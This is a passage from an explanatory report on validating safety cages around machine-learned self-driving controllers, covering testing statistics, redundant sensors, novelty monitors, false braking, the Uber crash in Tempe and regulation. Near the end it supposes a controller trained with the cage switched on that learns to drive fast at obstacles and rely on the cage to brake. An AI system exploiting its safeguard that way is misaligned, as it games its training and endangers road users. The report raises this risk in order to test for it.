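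Quasi-perfection is also easier than perfection to support with tests. A program that fails once in a trillion demands is almost as certain to pass ten million tests as a perfect one, so a clean record can't distinguish the two. If both count as good enough, the assessor doesn't need to distinguish them. In the table's example, ε is one in a million and the assessor starts with 22% confidence in perfection, the figure from the 27 programs.

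| Tests without failure | Upper limit on probability of imperfection | Upper limit on probability of not being quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 100,000 | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| 10 million | 76.0% | 0.014% |

The improvement comes only when the number of tests is well above 1/ε. If ε is 10⁻⁹ per mile, that is well over a billion miles, so a carmaker would still need evidence other than driving. A perfect cage also stays perfect with any controller, whereas retraining the controller could make a quasi-perfect cage's rare failures common.

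The results can also be extremely cautious. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 95% confident that the main channel fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that p_B is below 1%. The guaranteed upper limit on the average failure probability is still about 5%, because both channels might be useless in the remaining 5% of cases. If the assessor is also certain that the main channel fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and that p_B is at most 10%, the limit falls to about five in a million.

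A reviewer of their paper doubted that assessors would commit to even these few numbers when they could face legal consequences for an error. Zhao and colleagues accept that the task remains difficult, but argue that a few limits are much easier to justify than a complete description of the assessor's beliefs. If an assessor can't justify even those limits, they consider it safe and honest to refuse. The carmaker would then have to return to testing the final system directly.

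## Can the cage see what the controller misses?

A cage that follows its braking rule perfectly will still let the car hit a stalled truck that no sensor reports.

In *Synergistic Redundancy* (2022), Bansal, Yu and colleagues cite their earlier survey of fatal collisions involving automated driving, which found a known or suspected failure to detect an obstacle in every case. They blame part of the problem on networks that both detect and classify objects. A network that can't classify an object may fail to report it at all.

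A cage can get its information in three ways, and each leaves the maker with something different to validate.

| Source of the cage's information | When the cage misses the truck | What the maker has to validate |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's list of obstacles | Whenever the controller misses it | The controller's perception, as strictly as the cage |
| Separate sensors and software | When the cage's own sensors or software miss it | Each set of sensors, and how often both fail together |
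| A test of whether the input looks familiar | When the image looks ordinary but the network is wrong | How well unfamiliarity predicts this network's errors |

A cage that uses the controller's list of objects is the cheapest to build, and it can catch planning errors, such as when the controller lists the truck but drives at it anyway. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional monitors often assume the perception system's output is correct. That is reasonable for a factory robot whose laser directly measures the distance to any obstacle. But in a car that finds pedestrians with a neural network, the cage would share the network's mistakes and would not reduce the testing that perception needs.

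### Mobileye's square-root argument

If the cage has its own sensors, the car fails to detect a truck only if the cage's sensors and the controller's sensors both miss it at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use this to argue that a manufacturer can validate perception with far less data. Their company, Mobileye, supplies driver assistance and automated driving systems.

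Their target is at most one accident per billion hours of driving. To test for this directly, they would have to record more than a billion hours, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. Instead, they propose three subsystems, each based on a different technology, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. A subsystem can err by treating a dangerous situation as safe (a *miss*) or a safe one as dangerous (a *ghost*). Suppose each kind of error has a probability of at most p per hour in each subsystem.

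1. The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs.
2. If the subsystems failed independently, a given pair would both miss with probability p² at most. To allow for some dependence, the argument raises this limit to cp², where c is a constant.
3. The probability that the vote misses is therefore at most 3cp².
4. The same limit applies to ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most **6cp²**.

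If c is 1, the target of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one error in 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that each subsystem needs on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹.

Mobileye now uses two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, and each can drive a car by itself. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says each channel needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensor data early. This is the same square-root argument, since the square root of 100 million is 10,000. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* says the reduction also applies to later updates of each channel, but it uses millions of hours as the comparison.

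With only two channels, the square root applies to only one kind of error unless something else settles disagreements. If the car brakes when either channel reports a danger, misses fall to about p² but ghosts rise to about 2p. If it brakes only when both report one, ghosts fall to about p² but misses rise to about 2p.

The table shows how much the argument depends on c. It gives the error-free hours needed for 95% confidence in all six claims together (misses and ghosts for each of the three subsystems). The same recordings can be used for all three subsystems.

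| Assumption | Highest permitted error rate per subsystem | Error-free hours |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (c = 1) | 1 in 77,000 hours | 370,000 |
| c = 10 | 1 in 245,000 hours | 1.2 million |
| c = 100 | 1 in 775,000 hours | 3.7 million |
| Correlation of 0.01 between errors | 1 in 60 million hours | 290 million |
| Direct test of the whole system | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion |

The argument still holds with some dependence, because a hundredfold increase in c raises the hours only tenfold. But when errors are rare, even a weak correlation makes c very large. In the fourth row, c is about 600,000. Subsystems with such low error rates would almost never fail together if they were independent, so nearly all their joint failures come from shared causes.

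Gottschalk and colleagues did a similar calculation for camera images, using German accident statistics. In their most favourable case, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label. Two independent subsystems reduce this to 52 million images, but a correlation of 0.01 between them raises it to 37 billion. Measuring the correlation wouldn't reduce the data needed either, so the maker has to justify c in some other way.

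### What two sensors have in common

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify it by how the sensors work, but give no measurements of c. Radar works well in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can cause errors. Cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but expect the errors to differ. The camera would miss objects, while the lidar would report objects that aren't there because particles in the air reflect its pulses.

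The argument is strongest for glare. Low sun can wash out a camera image, but radar sends out its own signal and doesn't need daylight. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a white-sided lorry against a bright sky. The driver, who was supposed to be the backup, didn't see it either, because the driver and Autopilot both depended on visible light.

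The case for lidar is weaker in fog. Bansal and colleagues point out that fog can absorb a lidar's pulses as well as reflect them, so the lidar may miss obstacles at the same time as the camera. By their rule of thumb, a lidar with a 100-metre range in clear air reaches 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in fog. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a car in heavy fog to slow down because the lidar reports so many dangers. That works if the lidar reports false obstacles, but if the fog absorbs its pulses, the software has to treat the missing echoes as a warning.

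Unusual objects are a different problem, because the sensors may work perfectly. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an overturned truck, which belongs to a familiar category but looks unusual. They conclude that a backup sensor doesn't solve this. If engineers train the camera and lidar networks on upright trucks, both may fail to recognise one on its side.

Aslam and colleagues built a cage that compares the obstacles found by a camera network with those found by a lidar network. It raises an alarm if the two lists disagree about the area the car is about to enter. If both networks miss the overturned truck, the lists agree and the cage raises no alarm. They tried the cage on a model car in a laboratory and assessed it only qualitatively, so they did not estimate how often both networks would miss the same obstacle.

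Shared failures of this kind belong in M1, the term for shared mechanisms in Littlewood and Rushby's bound. The maker can leave some sensing errors out of the count. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a sensing failure matters only if it would prevent the car from complying with a verifiable safety model. Missing a parked car in a side street usually wouldn't. But leaving out such errors makes the direct test easier too, so it isn't an advantage of having two channels.

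### Checking only that something is there

A cage can brake for an obstacle without classifying it. Bansal and colleagues built one around Depth Clustering, an algorithm that groups neighbouring lidar points into objects by their geometry. It uses no machine learning and has no categories, so it detects an overturned truck as a large object. The cage compares these objects with the controller's list. If the controller has missed one and the car is in danger of hitting it, the cage brakes.

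From an earlier analysis of the algorithm, they derive a guarantee. An object y metres tall at a distance of x metres is always detected if

**y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034**

The constants depend on the lidar. With these values, the cage is guaranteed to detect a stalled truck 2.5 metres tall from 68 metres away, before the car reaches its 48-metre braking point. But at 48 metres, the guarantee covers only objects at least 1.74 metres tall. Bansal and colleagues take the back of an ordinary car to be 0.75 metres high, which the cage is guaranteed to detect from 21 metres. For a person lying on the road, perhaps 30 centimetres high, the distance is 9 metres. The cage may detect these objects sooner, but the maker can't rely on its doing so.

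The guarantee therefore holds only up to a certain speed. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, Bansal and colleagues calculate a maximum safe speed of 17.71 metres per second, about 40 miles an hour. They assume strong brakes, a margin of 10 centimetres and a computing delay of 10 milliseconds. They measured a worst-case computing time of 48 milliseconds for the cage, which would lower the limit only to 17.4 metres per second. With the weaker brakes, half-second delay and 5-metre margin of the stalled-truck example, the limit would be about 11 metres per second, or 25 miles an hour.

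They tested the cage in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, as the controller. The car approached a stationary vehicle from 10 distances at 8 speeds, ten times for each combination. In one set of runs, they introduced faults that made the controller miss the vehicle. Up to 17.71 metres per second, the car with these faults did as well as one that braked fully from the start of the run, the best possible response. At higher speeds it sometimes still stopped in time, partly because the cage had braked early for objects that weren't there.

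This is good evidence that the cage can make up for an obstacle the controller misses, but it comes from a single simulated scenario. The guarantee fails if an object is too narrow or too close to the lidar, or if rain or fog disturbs the pulses, so the maker has to validate those limits on real roads.

The cage checks only perception. If the controller lists an obstacle but then drives into it, the cage doesn't intervene. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting a deer, for example, may be better than swerving into another vehicle. But a malicious controller could therefore list every obstacle correctly and still cause a crash.

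Bansal and colleagues also say that the guarantees make the controller simpler and cheaper to test, though they didn't measure the saving. The claim is plausible for perception, because testers could spend less time on tall obstacles in clear weather and more on low objects, bad weather and higher speeds, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Recognising an unfamiliar image

An input monitor uses novelty detection to look for unfamiliar images instead of obstacles. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues proposed a standard way to compare such monitors, which they call supervisors, in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019). Some of these researchers also worked on the SMILE projects.

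A supervisor gives each image an *anomaly score*, and the car switches to a fallback if the score is above a threshold. The simplest score is 1 minus the highest probability that the network itself assigns to any category. If the network gives "truck" 40% and "sky" 35%, the score is 0.6, which would trigger a supervisor with a threshold of 0.5. If it gives "sky" 95%, the score is 0.05 and the image passes, even if it shows a truck. Another supervisor uses an *autoencoder*, a second network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Engineers train it on familiar images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

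Henriksson and colleagues tried the simple score on a network that sorted small pictures into ten categories with 91.9% accuracy. They mixed 10,000 familiar test pictures with 10,000 unfamiliar ones from another collection. In a pair with one picture of each kind, the unfamiliar picture would get the higher score about 86% of the time. A stricter threshold didn't remove every error, because the network misclassified some of the pictures with the lowest anomaly scores, and these confident mistakes are the ones a cage most needs to catch.

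The test also counted every answer about an unfamiliar picture as wrong, although the two collections shared some categories, including vehicles. A supervisor could therefore get credit for rejecting a picture that the network had classified correctly. Ferreira and colleagues object to judging monitors this way because unfamiliar inputs aren't always dangerous and familiar ones aren't always safe. Even the best image classifiers in their survey were wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test set assumed to resemble the training data. Ferreira and colleagues recommend counting how many of the network's errors a monitor catches, and the cage's coverage depends on the same count.

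A full comparison takes a lot of testing. Henriksson and colleagues specify six test cases and seven measures for each supervisor. In one case, the familiar images show dry roads in daylight, and the supervisor has to reject 75,000 images of night driving. There are 120,000 familiar images for training and 127,500 for testing. These images come from a collection of 74 five-minute videos, only about six hours of driving, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

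One of the seven measures is the share of unfamiliar images that a supervisor detects when it wrongly rejects 5% of the familiar ones. At ten images a second, a 5% error rate would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a car would need a far lower false alarm rate or a rule that combines many images.

### Validating a learned monitor

Engineers can also train a monitor to predict when the controller's network will do badly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*. They took 4,110 photographs of signs and applied every combination of five levels of haze and five levels of blur, producing 102,750 images. They then measured the network's accuracy for each of the 25 combinations. Above 70%, the car could drive normally. Between 40% and 70% it would have to slow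 down, and below 40% it would have to stop or hand over to a human.

The monitor learned to sort images into these three groups, using 82,200 for training and 20,550 for testing. It sorted 92% of the test images correctly and put more than 1,600 in the wrong group. The sign reader itself read 98% of the original photographs correctly. The two figures measure different tasks, but the monitor clearly made enough errors that its maker would still need to test it. Its accuracy may also be overstated, because the team shuffled the images before dividing them, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both sets.

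Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give three reasons why engineers at Bosch find learned perception hard to validate: nobody can specify the driving environment down to the pixel, no data set covers all the rare events, and the world keeps changing after the network's release. They suggest monitoring for unfamiliar data as one remedy, but a learned monitor has the same three problems.

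Even a small learned function takes a lot of work to justify. SMIRK is an open-source demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator and includes a detector for unfamiliar inputs. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) wrote a complete safety case for its learned component. They kept the operating domain as small as possible, but the method they followed still required 34 pieces of evidence. The resulting safety case, which they describe as large, covers requirements, training data, the trained model, its verification and its integration into the vehicle. They also warn that simulated data are a particularly limited source of negative examples, meaning images without the object the network is supposed to detect.

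Retraining the controller adds to the work. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021), the same research group's follow-up to its 2019 comparison, applied two supervisors to networks trained with different settings. It warns that designing and tuning a supervisor can be "volatile", especially when training has shifted the network's parameters. Vardal and colleagues include a step for recreating the monitors when engineers retrain the network.

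A monitor that uses only the image doesn't avoid this. Once engineers add pale trucks to the controller's training data, a pale truck is no longer unfamiliar, and the monitor should stop raising an alarm for it. The cage therefore has to change with the controller, and the maker loses the recurring saving of a fixed, proven cage. Artificial tests may not help much either. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) cautions that test images built to activate more of a network's neurons don't necessarily resemble the unfamiliar images it would meet in real use.

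The detection rates in these studies come from small classifiers built between 2019 and 2024, and a current monitor may do much better. But a better rate still has to be demonstrated, and demonstrated again after the monitor changes.

### When a learned cage may still help

A learned cage is easier to validate if its task is narrower than the controller's. A network that only decides whether the space ahead contains something solid doesn't need to tell a truck from a bus or predict where a cyclist will go. It has fewer ways to be wrong, and testers can mark each answer as right or wrong. They still need rare and difficult examples, but not for every category of object.

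Automatic labeling also helps. Vardal and colleagues added the haze and blur by computer and already knew what each sign said, so they could label 102,750 images without anyone inspecting each one. A carmaker could do something similar with recorded drives. If the car later passed safely through a space that the cage had reported as blocked, the report was probably false. This would be an easy way to find false alarms, but it wouldn't reveal obstacles the cage had missed. Artificial haze may also differ from real fog, so the carmaker would still need some images taken in real conditions.

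How sensitive the cage can be also depends on its fallback. If every alarm triggers full braking, the cage has to be right almost every time, but if an alarm only slows the car, the maker can choose a more sensitive threshold. Suppose an input monitor doesn't recognise the bleached image of the stalled truck and slows the car from 20 to 12 metres per second. The stopping distance falls from 48 to 23 metres, which gives the radar another 25 metres to detect the truck. This works only if the alarm comes early enough and slowing down is safe in the surrounding traffic.

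A maker can also add a learned monitor without relying on it in the safety argument. The maker then has to prove that the monitor's alarms don't make the car more dangerous, but not how many errors the monitor catches. The monitor may prevent crashes, but the maker can't use it to justify less testing of the controller.

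## How much testing do false interventions add?

A controller may brake needlessly now and then on its own, but a cage can brake needlessly while the controller is driving perfectly well.

Suppose the radar falsely detects an obstacle on a clear road ahead, and the cage brakes fully from 20 metres per second. Another driver is following 20 metres behind at the same speed and takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if both cars brake equally hard, the second hits the first about three seconds after the first starts to slow, while travelling 9 metres per second (20 miles an hour) faster. A gap of 30 metres would have been enough to prevent the collision. The harm from a false intervention therefore depends on the traffic behind as well as on the cage.

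A false intervention may also leave the car stuck. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, warn of rear-end crashes and note that frequent false alarms also make the system less available. If the radar keeps reporting the obstacle, a driverless car may block its lane until someone comes to move it. Every car in the fleet has the same cage, so one odd piece of metal in the road could stop them all in turn.

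### One threshold, two kinds of error

The cage in the stalled-truck example brakes when the truck is 48 metres away, which is too late on a slippery road. The designer can make it brake earlier. The table shows the effect of braking earlier at 20 metres per second, with the same half-second delay and no margin left at the end.

| Distance at which the cage brakes | Weakest braking that still stops the car in time | Time left before the car would reach the truck |
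|---|---|---|
| 48 metres | 5.3 m/s² | 2.4 seconds |
| 60 metres | 4.0 m/s² | 3.0 seconds |
| 77 metres | 3.0 m/s² | 3.9 seconds |
| 110 metres | 2.0 m/s² | 5.5 seconds |

An earlier trigger raises coverage because the cage can stop the car on slipperier roads, but it also leaves the controller less room to act. If the controller has detected the truck and will leave the lane with three and a half seconds to spare, a cage set to 60 metres doesn't interfere, but one set to 77 metres brakes. At 110 metres, the cage would brake for every queue at a traffic light, because a controller that slows at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared starts braking only about 100 metres away.

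The earlier formula for the crash rate left out crashes that the cage causes. With f for the number of false interventions per mile and q for the share of them that end in a crash, it becomes

**crash rate = h × (1 − c) + f × q**

Suppose the controller creates one hazardous situation every 10,000 miles, and triggering the cage earlier raises its coverage from 99.9% to 99.99%. That prevents 9 crashes per 100 million miles. If the earlier trigger also adds one false intervention every 10,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of those ends in a crash, it causes 10 crashes over the same distance. The car then has one more crash per 100 million miles than before, even though the cage misses only a tenth as many hazards.

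Carmakers made a similar argument against a US rule on automatic emergency braking, which is a simple safety cage around a human driver. In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, decided that new cars must stop without touching the vehicle or pedestrian ahead on every test run. For its consumer ratings, it had required five good runs out of seven. According to Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024), Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen, the supplier Bosch and several trade groups objected that the rule would cause mistaken braking. They reasoned that a car that must avoid all contact has to brake early, before it is clear that a crash is coming.

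NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) replied that well-designed systems shouldn't have this problem. Honda had given the example of a road that curves left with a car parked on the right, straight ahead of the approaching vehicle, and NHTSA answered that a system able to detect the shape of the road wouldn't brake. Better sensing does reduce false interventions at a given threshold, but the designer still has to choose a threshold for the cases that remain doubtful.

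The main industry group wanted the faster pedestrian tests to permit contact at up to 25 kilometres an hour, partly to reduce false alarms. If a car's brakes manage 6 metres per second squared, this would let it start braking only 4 metres later, or a fifth of a second later at 20 metres per second.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that the technology had progressed less than expected, and that cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a legal challenge by the carmakers had been on hold since February 2025. The delay supports the carmakers' complaint that the tests are hard to pass,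 but it doesn't settle the argument about false alarms. NHTSA is now asking the public for data on needless braking and its dangers, which are f and q in the formula.

### Thirty million ordinary miles

A team can stage an emergency to test whether the cage acts, but this can't reveal a false intervention because the cage is supposed to act in an emergency. False interventions happen in ordinary driving, which is why Littlewood and Rushby's bound on false alarms is the harder one to satisfy.

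Suppose the maker allows one harmful false intervention per 10 million miles, where "harmful" means that it causes a collision or leaves the car blocking traffic. By the failure-free mileage formula, the maker would have to log about 30 million miles of ordinary driving without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this. The allowed rate is ten times the target of 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile, so the maker also needs evidence that very few of these interventions cause a crash that counts toward the target.

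The 30 million miles of testing for false interventions are extra if the maker tests the controller and the cage separately. A maker who drives the finished vehicle for 300 million miles doesn't need to add them, because the cage is active throughout and any harm it does appears in the record. The controller's part of the separate testing was 36,900 miles, so the test for false interventions is about 800 times as long.

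Splitting the rate again doesn't help much. The maker could try to show that the cage makes less than one false intervention per 10,000 miles and that fewer than one in 1,000 false interventions does harm. At 97.5% confidence for each claim, the first requires 36,900 miles, but the second requires 3,690 harmless false interventions. At one per 10,000 miles, the fleet would have to drive 36.9 million miles to collect them.

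Track tests cover very little of this exposure. The US rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, has two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives at 80 kilometres an hour over a flat steel plate. Road crews lay similar plates across trenches, and a radar may mistake them for obstacles. In the other, the car drives between two stationary test vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The car passes each test if its emergency braking adds less than 0.25 g, or about 2.5 metres per second squared, to any braking by the driver.

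Each run starts five seconds before the car reaches the plate or the gap, which is 111 metres at that speed. Testers do both tests with and without the driver braking, so one run of each of the four versions covers less than half a kilometre in total. They work in daylight on a dry road, without rain, fog or low sun ahead. They also test with no bridge or overhead sign, so a cage could pass every run and still brake unnecessarily under a bridge.

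The rest of the evidence comes from customers. NHTSA expects manufacturers to fix false activations as product defects, and it monitors public complaints. When Automotive News reported the industry's objections in October 2024, the US government was already investigating braking problems in 3 million Hondas. If each of 3 million cars covers 10,000 miles a year, the fleet drives 30 million miles in about nine hours. Even at the allowed rate of one per 10 million miles, the fleet would have 3,000 harmful false interventions a year. Large fleets therefore reveal a fault quickly, but they do so by exposing customers and the drivers behind them to it.

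### Replaying drives and running the cage silently

A maker can collect most of the miles without letting the cage control the brakes. One way is to replay sensor data from recorded drives through the cage's software and count how often it would have intervened. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 30 million miles is a million hours of driving. A thousand computers running in real time could replay that in six weeks, provided the maker kept the raw data from uneventful driving too.

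The other way is to run the cage *silently*, so that it logs every decision in a moving car but has no connection to the brakes. At Waymo's 2026 pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, a fleet would gather 30 million miles in under two months of normal driving. Silent running also makes alarms easier to judge, because engineers can see whether the car continues safely without the cage intervening.

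Neither method shows what would have happened if the cage had braked. If the log records that a car was 20 metres behind, engineers can calculate whether its driver could have stopped, but the result depends on the reaction time they assume. A recording is also unreliable for predicting what would have happened after the first alarm, because a real cage would have delayed the car.

Retraining the controller makes some of the recordings obsolete. If the radar falsely detects an object under a bridge, the cage will probably brake there whichever controller is driving, so old recordings remain useful for finding such errors. But if the new controller passes parked vans 30 centimetres closer than the old one did, a cage that never intervened with the old controller may now brake on every narrow street, and no recording of the old controller would reveal this. The maker then has to drive new test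 miles or use a design that prevents such conflicts between controller and cage.

### A proof that the monitor won't object

Mehmed and colleagues propose such a design, in which the controller is called the "commander" and the cage is a "monitor" with its own sensors and software. The monitor independently calculates the *free space*, the area in which the car can safely move. A checker passes the commander's planned path to the steering and brakes only if the whole path lies inside that space.

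False alarms arise because the monitor is simpler and less precise than the commander. Suppose the commander can locate the side of a parked van to within 10 centimetres, while the monitor allows for an error of 50. A path 40 centimetres from the van is safe, but the checker rejects it. In the new design, the monitor sends its free space to the commander, which plans only within the area that both have marked as free. The commander now passes the van at 50 centimetres, and the checker accepts the path. A faulty monitor can't cause the commander to choose a dangerous path this way, because the overlap always lies within the commander's own free space.

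Mehmed and colleagues used *k-induction* to prove that this works in an abstract model. This method proves that a property always holds by showing that it holds for the first k steps from any starting point, and that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. An expert took less than a month to build the model and the proof, and a laptop checked the proof in seconds.

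The result is that if the commander works correctly, the checker blocks its path only when the monitor or the checker itself has failed. This depends on several assumptions:

- The commander, the monitor and the checker fail independently, and only one of them fails at a time.
- A checker that fails lets no path through, instead of passing on a wrong one.
- The commander receives the monitor's free space in time and plans inside it.
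- When both are working correctly, a path that suits both always exists.

The last assumption is doubtful on a narrow street. If two vans stand 2.6 metres apart, the usable gap is 2.4 metres for the commander and 1.6 metres for the monitor. A car 1.9 metres wide fits through the commander's gap but not the monitor's, so it stops even though nothing has failed.

The proof also counts a ghost obstacle as a monitor failure and allows the car to stop for it. It therefore rules out false alarms from differences in precision, but not those from bad sensor data, which the maker still has to look for in recordings. The proof does not cover missed hazards. The commander and the monitor are also less separate, because the commander now uses the monitor's output. A change to the monitor therefore changes how the car drives, and the maker has to test the driving again. Mehmed and colleagues accept that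 the ride may become less comfortable.

### The crash in Tempe

Engineers can also reduce false interventions by making the system wait before it brakes. Uber's self-driving division did this in its test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation.

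The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and changed the classification several times. With each change it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

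Uber's software then suppressed braking for one second. The company told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the system would check the hazard or the human operator would take over, but the system didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun. The operator was streaming a video on a phone. After that second, the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking couldn't prevent the crash, so it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

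Besides the delay, the software limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once under that limit, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 miles an hour. With the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which was four times as high, the same calculation gives a little over 20. A team that tested only the removal of the delay would have found a small benefit and missed the much larger one from also raising the limit.

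The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took over. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

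Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had made the system it was testing. However, a British research centre repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and the same model of car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

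The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection.

Any filter against false alarms is part of the safety cage, so the maker has to measure coverage with the filter on. If the filter delays the cage by one second, a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels another 20 metres before the cage acts. To stop in the same place, the cage in the stalled-truck example would have to trigger at 68 metres instead of 48, and it would then interrupt more of the controller's lane changes. The delay therefore doesn't avoid the trade-off between the two kinds of error.

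Testing two systems separately also can't show that they work together. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Volvo sold its emergency braking in ordinary cars, but the brake module wasn't set up to receive commands from both. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority when. It shortened the delay step by step, testing as it went, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at the 45 miles an hour they had driven in Tempe.

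It was reasonable to worry about needless braking. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count doesn't show how many followed needless braking. The current US rule, as published in the eCFR, generally forbids a switch that disables emergency braking but makes an exception when another system in the car would interfere with emergency braking. Read literally, the exception could cover an arrangement like Uber's.

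### After the cage intervenes

Most tests of a cage end when the car has stopped or the danger has passed, but on the road somebody then has to continue driving.

Handing control back to the controller can itself be dangerous. Suppose the cage brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, slows the car from 20 to 12 metres per second, and then releases the brakes. Many speed controllers add up the difference between target speed and actual speed over time, and accelerate harder as the total grows. If the controller received no signal that the cage was braking, it may accelerate hard as soon as the brakes are released. Testers therefore have to try the handover at different speeds, on bends and on wet roads, and with the controller halfway through a manoeuvre. If priority between the two systems depends on the circumstances, as it did in Uber's later design, each set of circumstances needs its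 own tests.

Some faults appear only when the cage triggers repeatedly. If the controller fails to detect a slow lorry ahead, the cage brakes, the gap opens and the cage releases the car. The controller then speeds up again and the cage brakes again, and each time the car behind could hit it. The system would pass a test that stops after one intervention.

The maker can add a rule that the car must pull over after, say, three interventions in a mile. False interventions come in clusters, which makes them more likely to trigger this rule. If they were independent and happened once every 10,000 miles, three in one mile would practically never occur. In heavy rain, however, the rate might rise to one a mile, and the chance of three or more in a given mile would then be 8%. The rule would leave cars stranded across the city, so the maker has to test it in the conditions that cause false interventions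 rather than rely on their average rate.

A controller may also come to depend on the cage. Suppose engineers train it by reinforcement learning with the cage switched on, and penalise it for crashing but not for triggering the cage. The cage prevents most crashes, so the controller is rarely penalised and may learn to drive fast towards obstacles and rely on the cage to brake. If hazardous situations rise from one per 10,000 miles to one per 100 miles, a cage with 99.99% coverage lets through 100 times as many crashes.

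Penalising interventions may still leave the controller with dangerous behaviour that the cage can't detect, a drawback that Koopman and colleagues warned of. Engineers can also deliberately make the controller depend on a backup, as Uber did when it left emergency braking to an operator who wasn't watching.

To detect this, the maker has to run each new controller in simulation with the cage off, then again with it on, and count the hazardous situations the controller creates each time. If it creates more with the cage on, the uncaged test's figure for h is too low for the caged car that customers will ride in.

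## What do manufacturers and safety rules accept as evidence?

NVIDIA, Waymo and Zoox each put a form of safety cage around a learned driving system, and each still describes testing the complete system before release. None of them says in its accounts of these designs that the cage let it test less. The main standards and regulations for automated driving don't set a smaller amount of testing for vehicles with a cage. Most of them set no amount at all, so a manufacturer can argue that its cage justifies fewer test miles, but an assessor doesn't have to agree.

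### A second driving system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Alpamayo, an *end-to-end* model that engineers train as a whole from sensor data to driving commands, does the core driving, and a conventional "classical safety stack" runs in parallel. In a January 2026 speech, which appears in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang said that Alpamayo drives if a "policy and safety evaluator" determines with confidence that it can handle the current situation safely. Otherwise the conventional system takes over.

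Huang's reasoning is similar to that of safety cage advocates. He says Alpamayo is very skilled, but "nobody knows until you drive it forever" whether it is perfectly safe. NVIDIA therefore guards it with a second, fully traceable system, whose decisions engineers can follow back through the software.

This cage can steer as well as brake, so it could keep the car from drifting into a truck alongside. But it is a complete driving system that Huang said took six or seven years to build, while Jackson and colleagues' monitor had only 32 lines of code. The usual argument for a cage is that checking an action is simpler than choosing one, which doesn't apply here because this cage also has to choose actions. If it makes testing easier, that must be because conventional software is easier to verify than a neural network that does the same job.

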